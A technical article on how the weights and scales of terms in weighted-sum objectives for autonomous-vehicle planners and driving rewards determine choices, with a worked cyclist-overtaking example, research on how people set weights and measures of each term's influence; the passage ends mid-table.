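# Normalising the terms of a weighted-sum objective in planning and reward design

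## Objectives built as weighted sums

A weighted-sum objective scores an option by measuring it in several respects, multiplying each measurement by a number called a weight, and adding the results. Planning software, such as the program that steers a self-driving car, uses these objectives to choose between possible actions. Engineers who train machine-learning systems use them to reward the behaviour they want a system to learn. The measurements usually have different units and very different scales. For example, the same sum may include seconds of delay and the probability of injury, so the weights alone do not show which measurement decides the outcome. Normalisation rescales the measurements before they are added, so that their sizes are comparable. There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to different choices.

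### The formula

With n measurements, the score of an option x is

$$J(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_n f_n(x)$$

Each f is a component, which measures one thing the designer cares about, such as delay or expected harm. Each w is the weight on that component. Lower component values are better unless stated otherwise, so the best option is the one with the smallest J.

Williams and Cai (2024), in *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*, give the textbook version of the weighted sum, in which no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 does not change the ranking of the options, because it multiplies every total by the same positive number. Four weights of 1, for example, give the same ranking as four weights of 0.25. People sometimes call this rescaling "normalising the weights", but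 it does not change the units or scales of the components.

Williams and Cai also describe a weight as the "relative importance" of its component, and *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) uses the same words. This is the natural way to read a weight, but its accuracy depends on what the weight multiplies.

A component can affect the choice only if it differs between the options. If every route to the airport has the same tolls, the tolls add the same amount to every total and cannot affect the choice of route, whatever their weight. A component's spread is how much it varies across the options. Two measures of spread are the range (the highest value minus the lowest) and the standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the mean).

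Some options are bad under any sensible weights, such as a car route that is both slower and more dangerous than another route to the same destination. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option beats it on one component without losing on another. *Multi-objective Optimization* (2023) notes that minimising a weighted sum whose weights are all positive always picks a Pareto-optimal option. If another option were at least as good on every component and better on one, its total would be lower, and it would have been picked instead. The guarantee fails if a weight is zero, because the sum ignores that component and can pick an option that another one beats there and matches everywhere else.

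This is a weak guarantee. It rules out options that could be improved on one component without making another worse, but there are often many Pareto-optimal options, and they can differ as much as cautious and reckless driving. The weights and scales of the components determine which one is chosen.

### Planning and reward design

In planning, the options can be compared directly at the moment of decision. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes such a planner, built at the Technical University of Munich. It generates many candidate trajectories, each specifying a path for the next few seconds and the speeds along it. It estimates the risk that each candidate would impose on every nearby road user, computes a total cost for each candidate and executes the one with the lowest total cost. It repeats this at every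 time step. In ordinary traffic, the total cost adds up terms for risk, comfort and mobility (getting there quickly), and the risk term is itself a weighted sum. An engineer who dislikes a decision can print the candidates and see which component made the difference.

Reward design scores behaviour instead, so that a system can learn a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the system acts in a simulator or in the world, receives a number called a reward after each step, and gradually adjusts its policy to increase the total. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, point out that the two tasks are equivalent in principle, because a reward is a cost times minus one, and good reward and cost functions should rank whole journeys in the same order.

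A planner settles the trade-off between terms afresh at every decision, over a list of candidates that an engineer can inspect, whereas a learning system settles it over a long run of experience and the engineer sees only the resulting driving. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained each driving agent for 1.5 million time steps. Their reward weighted speed at 0.7, progress at 0.1 and a penalty for jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) at 0.05. The speed component is a fraction of the desired speed and can never exceed 1, while the progress component is a distance. The reward also included one-off amounts of 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. It is hard to tell from these numbers how much risk a policy would accept to arrive sooner.

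*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that current work typically builds the reward as a weighted linear combination. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that designers have no intuitive guidelines for balancing the parts. Knox and colleagues asked researchers how they had designed their published driving rewards. All eight teams that replied had written down a linear sum, trained a system on it, and then changed the weights or the components by trial and error until the driving looked acceptable.

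The results can be odd. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions and compared two journeys under each: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the better score. Presumably none of those designers thought half a journey was worth a collision. But the rewards for moving along the road had piled up over the first half of the route, and the penalty for the crash was too small to cancel them. (The comparison adds up rewards without discounting later ones, although most of the systems did discount during training.)

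### The usual components

Knox and colleagues list what a driving objective might have to cover: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Four components are enough to show how a weighted sum behaves.

Delay is the simplest. It stands for mobility, and its unit is the second.

Expected harm is the probability of a collision times the harm that the collision would cause. Papers on vehicle planning usually call this quantity risk. Geisslinger and colleagues put harm on a scale from 0, a collision that hurts nobody, to 1, the greatest possible harm. Their model estimates it from the speeds, the masses, the angle of the collision and the part of the vehicle that takes the impact, using American crash records. Mass matters a good deal. The model splits the speed of the impact between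 the two parties in inverse proportion to their masses, so if a car of 1,500 kg hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist takes about 94% of it and the car about 6%. The same collision therefore gives two people very different risks, and the planner needs a way to combine them. One way is to take the mean:

$$\text{mean risk} = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_m}{m}$$

where R is one person's expected harm and m is the number of people. Dividing by m keeps a crowded street from inflating the component.

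The mean risk can be low even when one person bears nearly all of it. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore add an equality term, the average absolute difference in risk over all pairs of road users. For two people, this is |R₁ − R₂|. The term has the same scale as the mean risk because it averages differences between the same small numbers.

The greatest possible harm is the worst harm, on the 0 to 1 scale, from any collision that a trajectory might lead to, however unlikely. Geisslinger and colleagues take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for giving priority to whoever is worst off. Because this component isn't multiplied by a probability, which is usually tiny, they let the designer shrink it by raising it to a power of 1 or more. The example below uses a power of 1, which leaves it unchanged.

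Two components of a weighted sum can be on different scales even if neither has a unit. Expected harm and greatest harm, for example, both run from 0 to 1 in principle. In ordinary traffic, a collision is very unlikely, so expected harm stays close to zero, while the greatest harm can be 0.5 or 0.9.

Before setting any weight, the designer also has to decide whose view of the risk to use. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested this choice with a planner that trades risk against travel efficiency in one objective, with a single weight on the whole risk cost. They ran it on 683 simulated scenarios with three versions of the risk: as the car itself estimates it, as it would look to the other road users, and the average of the two. Changing only this definition altered the car's behaviour a good deal. Compared with the car's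 own view, the average lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8% to 22% and raised the car's own by 7% to 9%. The other vehicles in the simulation did not react to the car, so these percentages may not carry over to real streets.

### A car behind a cyclist

A car behind a cyclist on a two-way road can wait or pass, and passing takes it closer to the cyclist and towards the oncoming lane. Geisslinger and colleagues illustrate their planner with this situation, and Li and Okhrin use it as a test scenario. In Li and Okhrin's simulation, with dense oncoming traffic, the agent trained on speed, progress and comfort without any term for other people's risk tried to squeeze past. Their full system, which also had to keep expected harm under a limit, stayed behind the cyclist. Two simplified versions with the same limit still tried to overtake, so a term for harm does not guarantee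 caution.

The running example has three options, and its numbers are invented. Risks are in units of 0.00001, so a cyclist's risk of 9 means an expected harm of 0.00009.

| Option | Delay (seconds) | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Mean risk | Risk gap | Greatest harm (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wait | 12 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B, pass slowly | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
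| C, pass fast | 0 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0.9 |

The cyclist would suffer the greatest harm in each case, and dividing the expected harm in the table by the harm of a collision gives the chance that one occurs. Under C, an expected harm of 0.00009 and a harm of 0.9 imply a chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance is 1 in 20,000 under B and 1 in 100,000 under A, where the car only follows. Risks in simulated planning tests are sometimes much higher. Li and Okhrin's full system, for example, kept the risk to others at about 0.1 for most of the cyclist scenario. But the scenes in such tests are short and often dangerous, whereas this example is meant to be an ordinary pass on an ordinary road.

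The objective has four components: delay, mean risk, risk gap and greatest harm. The table includes the two personal risks only because the mean and the gap are calculated from them. A scores lowest on mean risk, risk gap and greatest harm, C has the shortest delay, and B beats each of the others on at least one component. All three options are therefore Pareto-optimal, so the guarantee that came with positive weights does not rule out any of them.

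Now set every weight to 1 and add the components in their own units, writing the risks out in full:

- A: 12 + 0.000003 + 0.000002 + 0.4 = 12.400005
- B: 4 + 0.00002 + 0.00002 + 0.6 = 4.60004
- C: 0 + 0.00006 + 0.00006 + 0.9 = 0.90012

Rounded, the totals are 12.4, 4.6 and 0.9. C wins by a wide margin, although it is the worst on every component except delay. Its mean risk is twenty times that of waiting, and its gap is thirty times as large. Together those two components add 0.00012 to its total, so deleting both from the objective would leave the totals unchanged to three decimal places.

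Equal weights are a common starting point when nobody has a better idea, and they seem neutral. Geisslinger and colleagues ran their simulations with equal weights on their ethical principles, but stressed that society should agree on the right values. Li and Okhrin gave mean risk, equality and greatest harm a weight of 3.33 each. In the example, all four weights were 1, but this did not make the terms equally important, because the objective put twelve seconds ahead of the cyclist's safety without anyone choosing that priority.

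## What the weights mean

When all four weights are 1, one unit of any component counts as much as one unit of any other. One second of delay therefore counts as much as a mean risk of 1, which few people would knowingly accept, because a mean risk of 1 means that both the occupant and the cyclist are certain to suffer the greatest possible harm.

Ralph Keeney's *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another. This is an exchange rate with units, such as seconds per unit of risk. The ratio of two raw weights always fixes such a rate.

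### The exchange rate between delay and risk

Take delay d and mean risk r alone, and leave the other two components of the example aside:

$$J = w_d\,d + w_r\,r$$

Suppose a change of trajectory lowers mean risk by Δr and adds a delay of Δd. The total changes by w_dΔd − w_rΔr, which is zero when

$$\frac{\Delta d}{\Delta r} = \frac{w_r}{w_d} = k$$

So k is the exchange rate, in seconds per unit of mean risk. Lowering mean risk by Δr improves the objective only if the added delay is shorter than kΔr. In *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, Hobbs (1980) likewise states that the weights in any weighted sum reflect the trade-offs people are willing to make only if the weights are proportional to the relative value of unit changes.

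Dividing J by w_d does not change the ranking and leaves a single unknown, d + kr. The three options then score:

- A (wait): 12 + 0.000003k
- B (pass slowly): 4 + 0.00002k
- C (pass fast): 0.00006k

Comparing them in pairs gives three inequalities:

- C beats B if 0.00006k < 4 + 0.00002k, so 0.00004k < 4 and k < 100,000.
- B beats A if 4 + 0.00002k < 12 + 0.000003k, so 0.000017k < 8 and k < 470,600 (rounded).
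- C beats A if 0.00006k < 12 + 0.000003k, so 0.000057k < 12 and k < 210,500 (rounded).

The objective selects C when k is below 100,000 seconds per unit of mean risk, B between 100,000 and about 470,600, and A above that. C and A tie at about 210,500, but this does not affect the choice because B beats both there.

Each threshold is the extra time needed to remove one unit of risk by moving to the next more cautious option. Going from C to B adds 4 seconds and removes 0.00004 of mean risk, or 1 second for every 0.00001. Going from B to A adds 8 seconds and removes 0.000017, or about 4.7 seconds for every 0.00001. The second step takes more time per unit of risk removed because slow passing has already removed most of the risk.

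A delay of 100,000 seconds is about 28 hours, and one of 470,600 seconds is about five and a half days. An objective that makes the car wait behind the cyclist therefore counts the greatest possible harm to two people as worse than delaying one car for five and a half days. Most people would presumably accept a far longer delay to prevent that harm. Yet even the five-and-a-half-day figure requires a risk weight nearly half a million times the delay weight, which looks far out of proportion in a configuration file.

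### Changes that leave every choice alone

Multiplying a component by a positive constant c and dividing its weight by c changes nothing, because for every option

$$\frac{w}{c}\,(c\,f) = w\,f$$

An engineer can measure delay in minutes instead of seconds without changing the value of any term or total, as long as the weight per minute is 60 times the weight per second.

Changing the unit of delay without converting its weight can change which option the car chooses. With a weight of 1 per second of delay and 200,000 per unit of mean risk, the totals are 12.6 for A, 8 for B and 12 for C, and the car passes slowly. If the engineer switches to minutes but leaves both weights as they were, the totals become 0.8, about 4.07 and 12, and the car waits, because the exchange rate is now 200,000 minutes per unit of risk, sixty times what it was.

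Very different weights can also describe the same objective. If delay in seconds has a weight of 1, a weight of 200,000 on risk expressed as a plain number is equivalent to a weight of 2 on risk in hundred-thousandths, or 0.0002 on risk in billionths. The risk weight is larger than the delay weight in the first two versions and smaller in the third, but the car drives identically under all three.

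Adding a constant b to a component makes no difference either, and here the weight needs no correction:

$$w\,(f + b) = w\,f + w\,b$$

The extra amount wb cancels because it is the same for every option, like equal tolls on every route to the airport. If the rest of the journey takes 600 seconds for every option, the designer can replace delay with total travel time and get the same choices. A penalty for each second of driving does not cancel, because it adds more to a slow option than to a fast one.

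These two results cover only multiplying a term by a positive constant and adding a constant to it. A nonlinear transformation can change which option the objective selects. For example, miles per gallon and gallons per mile describe the same car, but one is the reciprocal of the other, so no single constant converts the weight on one into the weight on the other.

### Importance without amounts

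Williams and Cai describe a weight as "relative importance", which suggests a rival reading in which a weight measures how much something matters in general, whatever options are available. This reading has some appeal, because a designer who believes that safety matters more than delay believes it both on a quiet road and in heavy traffic, and may not see why the weight should depend on units or on the options.

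But the belief that safety matters more than delay is compatible with all three choices in the example. Someone who passes fast can sincerely hold it, because they would slow down for a large enough reduction in risk and do not think this one is large enough. Translating the belief into "the weight on risk is larger than the weight on delay" does not help, because its truth depends on the units. With risk as a plain number and delay in seconds, the statement is true at exchange rates of 50,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000, which lead to choices C, B and A respectively. With risk in billionths, it is false at all three. The belief can inform a weighted sum only once somebody specifies the amounts of safety and delay being compared.

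People don't seem to notice this gap. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, remarks that they find it surprisingly easy to call health more important than money without paying much attention to the amount of either.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, give an example in which the weights have to change although the person's preferences do not. Someone choosing a flat values a $20 cut in rent, from $300 to $280, as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. An analyst scores each component from 0 at its worst level to 100 at its best. If the rent cut is worth 10 points and the shorter commute 50, rent needs five times the weight of distance to make the two changes equal. If the distance scale instead runs only from 15 miles to 5, the same commute is worth the full 100 points, and rent needs ten times the weight.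 If weights measured importance, rent would have become twice as important relative to distance, yet this person would make the same trades as before.

### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, the analyst asks a person directly about amounts of change. The analyst describes an imaginary option with the worst value on every component, and asks which component the person would most like to move from its worst value to its best. That move, or swing, gets 100 points, and the person rates each of the other swings against it.

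In the example, the imaginary option has a delay of 12 seconds and a mean risk of 0.00006. The best values are 0 seconds and 0.000003. Suppose the designer would improve the risk first, and so gives 100 points to the swing of 0.000057 in mean risk and then 50 points to the swing of 12 seconds. Twelve seconds are worth half the risk swing, so the whole risk swing is worth 24 seconds. The exchange rate is therefore 24 / 0.000057, or about 421,000 seconds per unit of mean risk, and the objective picks B.

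If the designer had said 40 instead of 50, the risk swing would have been worth 30 seconds and the rate would have been about 526,000, enough to make the car wait. The choice flips at about 45 points, and few people can reliably tell 40 from 50. It therefore helps to show the designer the result as a concrete trade. An answer of 50 implies that they would accept at most 7.2 seconds of delay to reduce the mean risk from B's level to A's, but waiting adds 8 seconds. If they would accept an 8-second delay for that reduction, their answer should have been lower than 50.

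Swing weights apply only to the ranges used to set them. Suppose that waiting is impossible and only B and C remain. The delay swing shrinks to 4 seconds and the risk swing to 0.00004. A designer who still values risk at 421,000 seconds per unit values that risk swing at about 16.8 seconds, so the delay swing should get 24 points. If they give it 50 again out of habit, they unintentionally cut their exchange rate to 200,000 seconds per unit.

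### Experiments on changing ranges

Baron reports that Keeney, in 1992, called too little sensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake". Keeney's later paper on value trade-offs describes 12 common mistakes. Experiments mostly support his claim about range.

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt gave 24 psychology students two problems, choosing a flat and choosing a site for a liquefied natural gas plant, each with five options and six components. The students weighted the components, then weighted them again after the range of one had changed. For example, the number of break-ins per year ran from 0 to 20 in one version and from 0 to 15 in the other. They were told to take ranges into account. Four students could not follow the procedure. The other 20 produced 40 revised weights. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction, about as many as guessing would give, and only one was correct.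 The required changes were small, though, so random variation could have hidden some real adjustment.

A follow-up experiment made the change in range hard to miss. Students saw three cars with mileages of 30, 20 and 10 miles per gallon and different weights in pounds. They were told that the experimenter considered mileage twice as important as weight, given the range available. The mileages were then doubled to 60, 40 and 20, which should have doubled the ratio of the importance weights from 2:1 to 4:1. Of 34 students asked whether the importance weights should change, 24 said no and five gave exactly the right answer. Another 35 were told to change the ratio, but only seven moved it in the right direction, and about twice as many moved it in the wrong one.

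The expected answer assumes that each extra mile per gallon is worth the same, but a student thinking about fuel could reasonably disagree. Over 12,000 miles, cars that do 10 and 30 miles per gallon use 1,200 and 400 gallons, a gap of 800. After the doubling, the gap is only 400 gallons, so the weight on mileage should fall. This might explain some of the answers in the wrong direction, but not the 24 who saw no need for a change.

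Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, measured the size of the adjustment with an index that is 0 if people leave their weights alone and 1 if they adjust them fully. Someone who should change a weight ratio from 2:1 to 4:1 but stops at 3:1 scores 0.5. According to Monat's (2009) summary in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, their results ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. People adjusted too little under both methods they tested, but the shortfall was smaller when a regression recovered the weights than when people stated the ratios directly.

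Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking in two experiments. Baron describes the task, which concerned job offers. Starting salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and holidays ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. The range of holidays is twice as wide in the second version, so its weight relative to salary should double. The three methods gave these results on the index, as Monat reports them:

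| Method | What the person does | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Direct importance weights | Rates how important each component is | 0.12 |
| Swing weights | Rates one worst-to-best move as a fraction of another | 0.62 |
| Trade-off weights | Changes a value, such as the top salary, until two ranges matter equally | 0.63 to 0.78 |

People adjust their weights to the ranges more when the question makes them compare amounts. A later experiment, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found that swing and trade-off weights responded to ranges significantly more than direct weights or weights from the analytic hierarchy process, which derives them from pairwise comparisons. But no method in Fischer's experiments produced full adjustment, and trade-off judgments gave the most important component more weight than the other two methods did.

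Errors in the weights may do limited practical damage. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights and the correct weights gave different best options in only 3 of 40 cases. Similarly, B stays the best option in the car example while the exchange rate rises almost fivefold, though an error can change the best option when the rate is close to a threshold.

Monat draws the opposite lesson from these experiments. He argues that if people think of importance as fixed, analysts should fix the scales too. Each person uses their own experience to name a value they would rate 0 and a value they would rate 10, then gives ordinary importance weights that stay the same whatever the options are. He tested this on 42 students and staff with three cars priced within $200 of each other. Six people ended up preferring the Cavalier to the Saturn under swing weighting,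 but nobody did under fixed scales. The Saturn cost $100 more and was at least as good in every other respect. About two-thirds of the participants also preferred giving importance weights.

The test somewhat favours Monat's method, because he deliberately chose cases in which a heavily weighted component barely varies and judged the answers by his own view of the better car. The Saturn's advantages were one mile per gallon and one point for style, and a buyer could reasonably prefer to keep the $100. His fixed scales also reintroduce the exchange rate. If price runs from $12,000 to $20,000 with a weight of 0.7, and mileage from 12 to 35 miles per gallon with a weight of 0.1, each extra mile per gallon offsets about $50 in price. The weights can now express importance because each applies to a stated range.

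Monat also counts some earlier experiments by Jane Beattie and Baron as evidence that people neglect ranges, but Baron reads them differently. The participants rated whole options, and the experimenters worked out how much of one component made up for a change in another. That quantity is an exchange rate, which should stay the same when the range changes, and it mostly did. A weight should change with the range only if its component has been rescaled to that range, so an experiment has to make clear whether it measured that kind of weight or a raw one.

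People's exchange rates aren't very stable either. Baron cites a study of car safety devices in which people would pay on average only 20% more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. If the smaller cut is worth $100 and the larger $120, people would pay $25 for each 1 in 100,000 removed by the smaller cut, but $10 for each removed by the larger. A designer who set the risk weight from such answers would get a rate two and a half times as high by asking about the smaller cut instead of the larger.

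Baron asked 53 people about shopping trips. They would pay about $16 to shorten a trip by an hour when buying a $90 CD player, and about $29 when buying a $270 television. When he asked instead how much longer they would travel for a discount, their answers implied about $40 an hour for $20 off a CD player and $76 an hour for $60 off a television. An hour is worth the same whatever someone is buying, so at least some of these rates must be wrong. Baron prefers to fix this by showing people their inconsistencies and letting them decide which answer to change. In earlier work on health, he and his colleagues found that people did not seriously object to this, and that different measures agreed better afterwards.

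### Inferring weights from behaviour

If stated weights are unreliable, a designer might try to infer the weights from what a system does. If the car in the example minimises a weighted sum of delay and mean risk, and estimates both as in the table, then passing slowly implies an exchange rate between 100,000 and about 470,600, while waiting implies only a lower limit.

Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, applies the idea to systems that have hidden objectives. With a continuous control such as speed, the inference can yield a single number instead of a range. At the best speed u, a slight change neither raises nor lowers the total. If p is the probability of an accident and q the probability of arriving late, then

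$$w_p\,\frac{dp}{du} + w_q\,\frac{dq}{du} = 0 \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{w_p}{w_q} = -\frac{dq/du}{dp/du}$$

Suppose that driving 1 km/h faster would raise the chance of an accident by 0.00001 and lower the chance of being late by 0.01. If the car still holds its speed, its objective penalises an accident at least 1,000 times as heavily as being late.

Bontempi simulated a car that has to cover 250 km in 4 hours under ten control laws, which set the speed from the car's position. He describes each law by the average of the two derivatives. Under the aggressive laws, the car travels at speeds where going faster adds a lot of accident risk and reduces lateness only a little, which implies a low relative weight on accidents. The careful laws show the reverse. His formula for the ratio over a whole journey mistakenly adds up the ratios from each moment. His own condition for the optimum gives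 the sum of one set of derivatives divided by the sum of the other. If the ratio were 3 at each of four moments, the published formula would give 12 instead of 3.

He also simulated 20 systems that make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to brake for a possible pedestrian, and recovered the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss in each system's loss function. These systems were built to minimise this kind of loss, so the method's main assumption was true from the start. The ten control laws had no true weights to check the results against.

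Bontempi also attributes the inferred weights to anyone who accepts the system's behaviour. In his example, a driver in Naples who accepts the driving style of a car trained in the Arizona desert implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the car's designers intended. That follows only if she knows how much more dangerous the same driving is in Naples, which she may not. The inference also depends on the analyst's estimates. If the analyst underestimates how fast accident risk rises with speed by a factor of ten, the inferred weight on accidents will be ten times too high.

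## Which term dominates the sum

With raw weights of 1, the car would accept up to one extra second of delay to lower the greatest harm by 1. Behind the cyclist, the options differ by at least 4 seconds in delay and at most 0.5 in greatest harm, so delay dominates the sum and determines the choice.

A term dominates when its weight times its spread across the available options is so large that the other terms rarely change the choice. The reason for using the spread is clear from the difference between two totals:

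$$J(x) - J(y) = w_1\,[f_1(x) - f_1(y)] + \dots + w_n\,[f_n(x) - f_n(y)]$$

The other terms can reverse delay's ranking of two options only if their weighted differences add up to more than the difference in delay. In the example, the ranges of the other three terms add up to about 0.5. Any values within those ranges would leave C first, B second and A last.

Here the other terms never change the choice. Over many decisions, the designer has to set a threshold for "rarely", such as 1 choice in 100.

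### Large weights, large values and important terms

Whether a term dominates the sum depends on its range as well as its weight. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes a driving reward whose coefficients run from 3.0 for collisions to 0.000025 for each time step. They differ by a factor of 120,000, but they don't show how much each component varies. In the car example, considering only delay and mean risk, the weights are 1 and 200,000. Multiplied by the terms' ranges, these give 12 and 11.4, so the two terms are almost evenly matched. The car passes slowly, which it would not do under either term alone.

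Some authors define dominance by the size of a term's values. The RDocumentation page for the R package spsann warns that the function with the largest values may have "numerical dominance". *A Genetic Algorithm Approach for an Equitable Treatment of Objective Functions* (Gabli, Jaara and Mermri, 2014) likewise treats a function as dominant when it is much greater than another. In the paper's example, one function lies between 1,000 and 50,000 and another between 0 and 1, so the function with the larger values also has the wider range. With the paper's weights of 0.0001 and 0.9999, the weighted ranges are 4.9 and about 1.

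A term's size doesn't determine how much it varies between options, though. Total travel time, which adds the same 600 seconds to every option's delay, makes up over 99% of every total but leads to the same choice as delay.

A method that balances the sizes of the terms can let a constant that no option can avoid change the decision. Gabli and colleagues reset the weights at each step of their search so that the weighted terms are about equal at the best solution found so far. If their rule is applied to travel time and greatest harm, starting from equal weights, C is best at first, with values of 600 and 0.9. The rule then makes one unit of greatest harm worth about 667 seconds, and the car waits. Delay leaves out the 600 seconds that every option takes, so C's delay is zero. With delay in place of travel time, the rule keeps the old weights, and the car passes fast.

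Dominance is also different from moral or practical importance. Delay dominates the example even though most people would care more about the cyclist.

### Weight times range

The quickest way to measure a component's influence is to multiply its weight by its range. With raw weights of 1, the products are 12 for delay, 0.5 for greatest harm, 0.000058 for the risk gap and 0.000057 for mean risk, so delay has 24 times the influence of greatest harm by this measure.

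The measure also shows that greatest harm outweighs mean risk by about 8,800 to 1, an imbalance that the delay term hides. Without that term, the objective would almost ignore the probability of a collision. A manoeuvre with a greatest harm of 0.59 and a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the cyclist would beat passing slowly, which has a greatest harm of 0.6 and a 1 in 20,000 chance. The car would be 200 times as likely to hit the cyclist in exchange for a 0.01 reduction in greatest harm.

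However, a term's range depends only on the two most extreme options, and the two best options may be different ones. If we add a fourth option to the example, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, a greatest harm of 0.4 and negligible risk, its total is 0.7, against 0.9 for C, so it is chosen. The ranges are still 12 and 0.5, but the choice between the two best options depends on greatest harm because their delays are nearly equal. This can happen often in a planner that generates many similar trajectories.

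### The covariance share

The covariance share takes every option into account. It measures how much of the variation in the totals comes from each term:

$$s_i = \frac{w_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, J)}{\mathrm{Var}(J)}$$

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The shares add up to 1 because J is the sum of the weighted components. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) traces the measure to 1968 work on educational tests by Stanley and Wang, who called it the effective weight.

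Shear and Nath (2024), in *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings*, used it to check how Colorado rates its schools. The state gives growth in students' test scores the largest weight in its high-school ratings, because it considers growth a better sign of a school's quality than average achievement. Across 420 high schools, growth had the smallest share:

| Component | Weight | Standard deviation | Weight × standard deviation | Covariance share |
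|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 30% | 21.8 | 6.5 | 38.8% |
| Growth | 40% | 12.9 | 5.2 | 28.7% |
| Readiness for college and work | 30% | 19.2 | 5.8 | 32.5% |

All three components are percentages of the points available, so they already had the same unit. Growth lost influence because schools differed less on it.

Shear and Nath point out that even in the ideal case, where components are uncorrelated and equally variable, their shares are proportional to the squares of their weights rather than the weights themselves. Weights of 2 and 1 therefore produce shares of 80% and 20%.

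In the car example, delay has a share of about 1.04 and greatest harm about −0.04. To see where the negative share comes from, split the covariance of greatest harm with the total into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{harm}, J) \approx \mathrm{Var}(\text{harm}) + \mathrm{Cov}(\text{harm}, \text{delay}) \approx 0.04 - 0.98 = -0.94$$

The two risk components are too small to matter. The variance of J is about 23, so the harm term's share is −0.94 / 23, or about −0.04. The share is negative because greatest harm goes up as delay goes down, and delay largely determines the total, so the options with the highest greatest-harm values have the lowest totals. The harm term still adds a penalty to each option, but it offsets some of the variation in the delay term and so slightly narrows the gaps between the totals. Without it, the variance of the totals would be about 25 instead of 23. Delay's share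 exceeds 1 because the harm term's share is negative.

Paruolo and colleagues object that a proper share of the variance cannot be negative. They prefer the correlation ratio, the fraction by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if one component were held fixed. It is never negative, and when the component and the total are linearly related, it equals their squared correlation.

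Squared correlation seems a poor substitute in planning. It is about 0.90 for greatest harm and 0.82 for mean risk, even though mean risk adds almost nothing to the totals. Mean risk scores highly only because it falls as delay rises, and squaring hides the negative sign. Shear and Nath warn that correlations can make a component look more influential than it is.

*Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) addresses part of this problem by splitting the correlation ratio into a component's own contribution and a contribution from its correlation with others. If nearly all of the ratio comes from correlation, changing the component's weight may do very little. The paper also treats a negative contribution from correlation as a sign of a conceptual problem, because the components of an index should normally point the same way. That advice suits a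 ranking of countries better than a planner. A car's objective includes both delay and risk, and needs weights for them, because reducing one often increases the other.

Another weakness of the covariance share for planning is that it counts options the planner would never choose. Counting every option makes sense for a school rating, which gives every school a score, but a planner acts only on the option with the lowest total.

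### The removal test

The removal test looks at the choices themselves. Delete a term, run the same decisions again and count how many choices change. With raw weights of 1, the three measures give these results for the car, which passes fast (C) under the full objective:

| Term | Weight × range | Covariance share | Choice without the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 12 | 1.04 | A |
| Greatest harm | 0.5 | −0.04 | C |
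| Risk gap | 0.000058 | −0.000005 | C |
| Mean risk | 0.000057 | −0.000005 | C |

Deleting the last three terms together also leaves C in place. Deleting terms is the most direct test of dominance, but one scene is a very small sample. A designer would need to repeat the test on scenes that resemble the driving the car will do.

Changing a weight slightly can give a different answer from deleting the term. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both tests on a vehicle planner that rewards progress and comfort and penalises collisions and driving too close to others. On a benchmark of difficult traffic scenes, varying the weights had only a minor effect on the planner's score. Deleting whole terms lowered the score more, especially when the term was progress. These tests measured driving scores, however, and a planner can make different choices and still get the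 same score. The car example shows how a term can be essential even if its exact weight hardly matters. With only delay and mean risk in the sum, B remains the best option over a nearly fivefold range of weights on risk, but deleting risk switches the choice to C.

A system that learns from the sum must be retrained when a term is deleted. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports that removing the speed term from a driving reward lowered the score from 90.38 to 87.44, whereas leaving the distance term unnormalised lowered it to 50.49. Designers can also add terms one at a time. In *CAR-VLA* (2026), training on only a driving reward and a reward for correctly formatted output raised the progress score from 86.3 to 93.5, while scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap each fell by 1 to 1.5 points.

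### Counting the same thing twice

The removal test can fail when two terms do the same job. In the car example, mean risk and the risk gap are almost perfectly correlated, because the cyclist bears most of the risk and both components rise with it. Give each of them a weight of 150,000, keep delay at 1 and leave out greatest harm:

| Terms in the sum | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, mean risk and risk gap | 12.75 | 10 | 18 | B |
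| Delay and mean risk | 12.45 | 7 | 9 | B |
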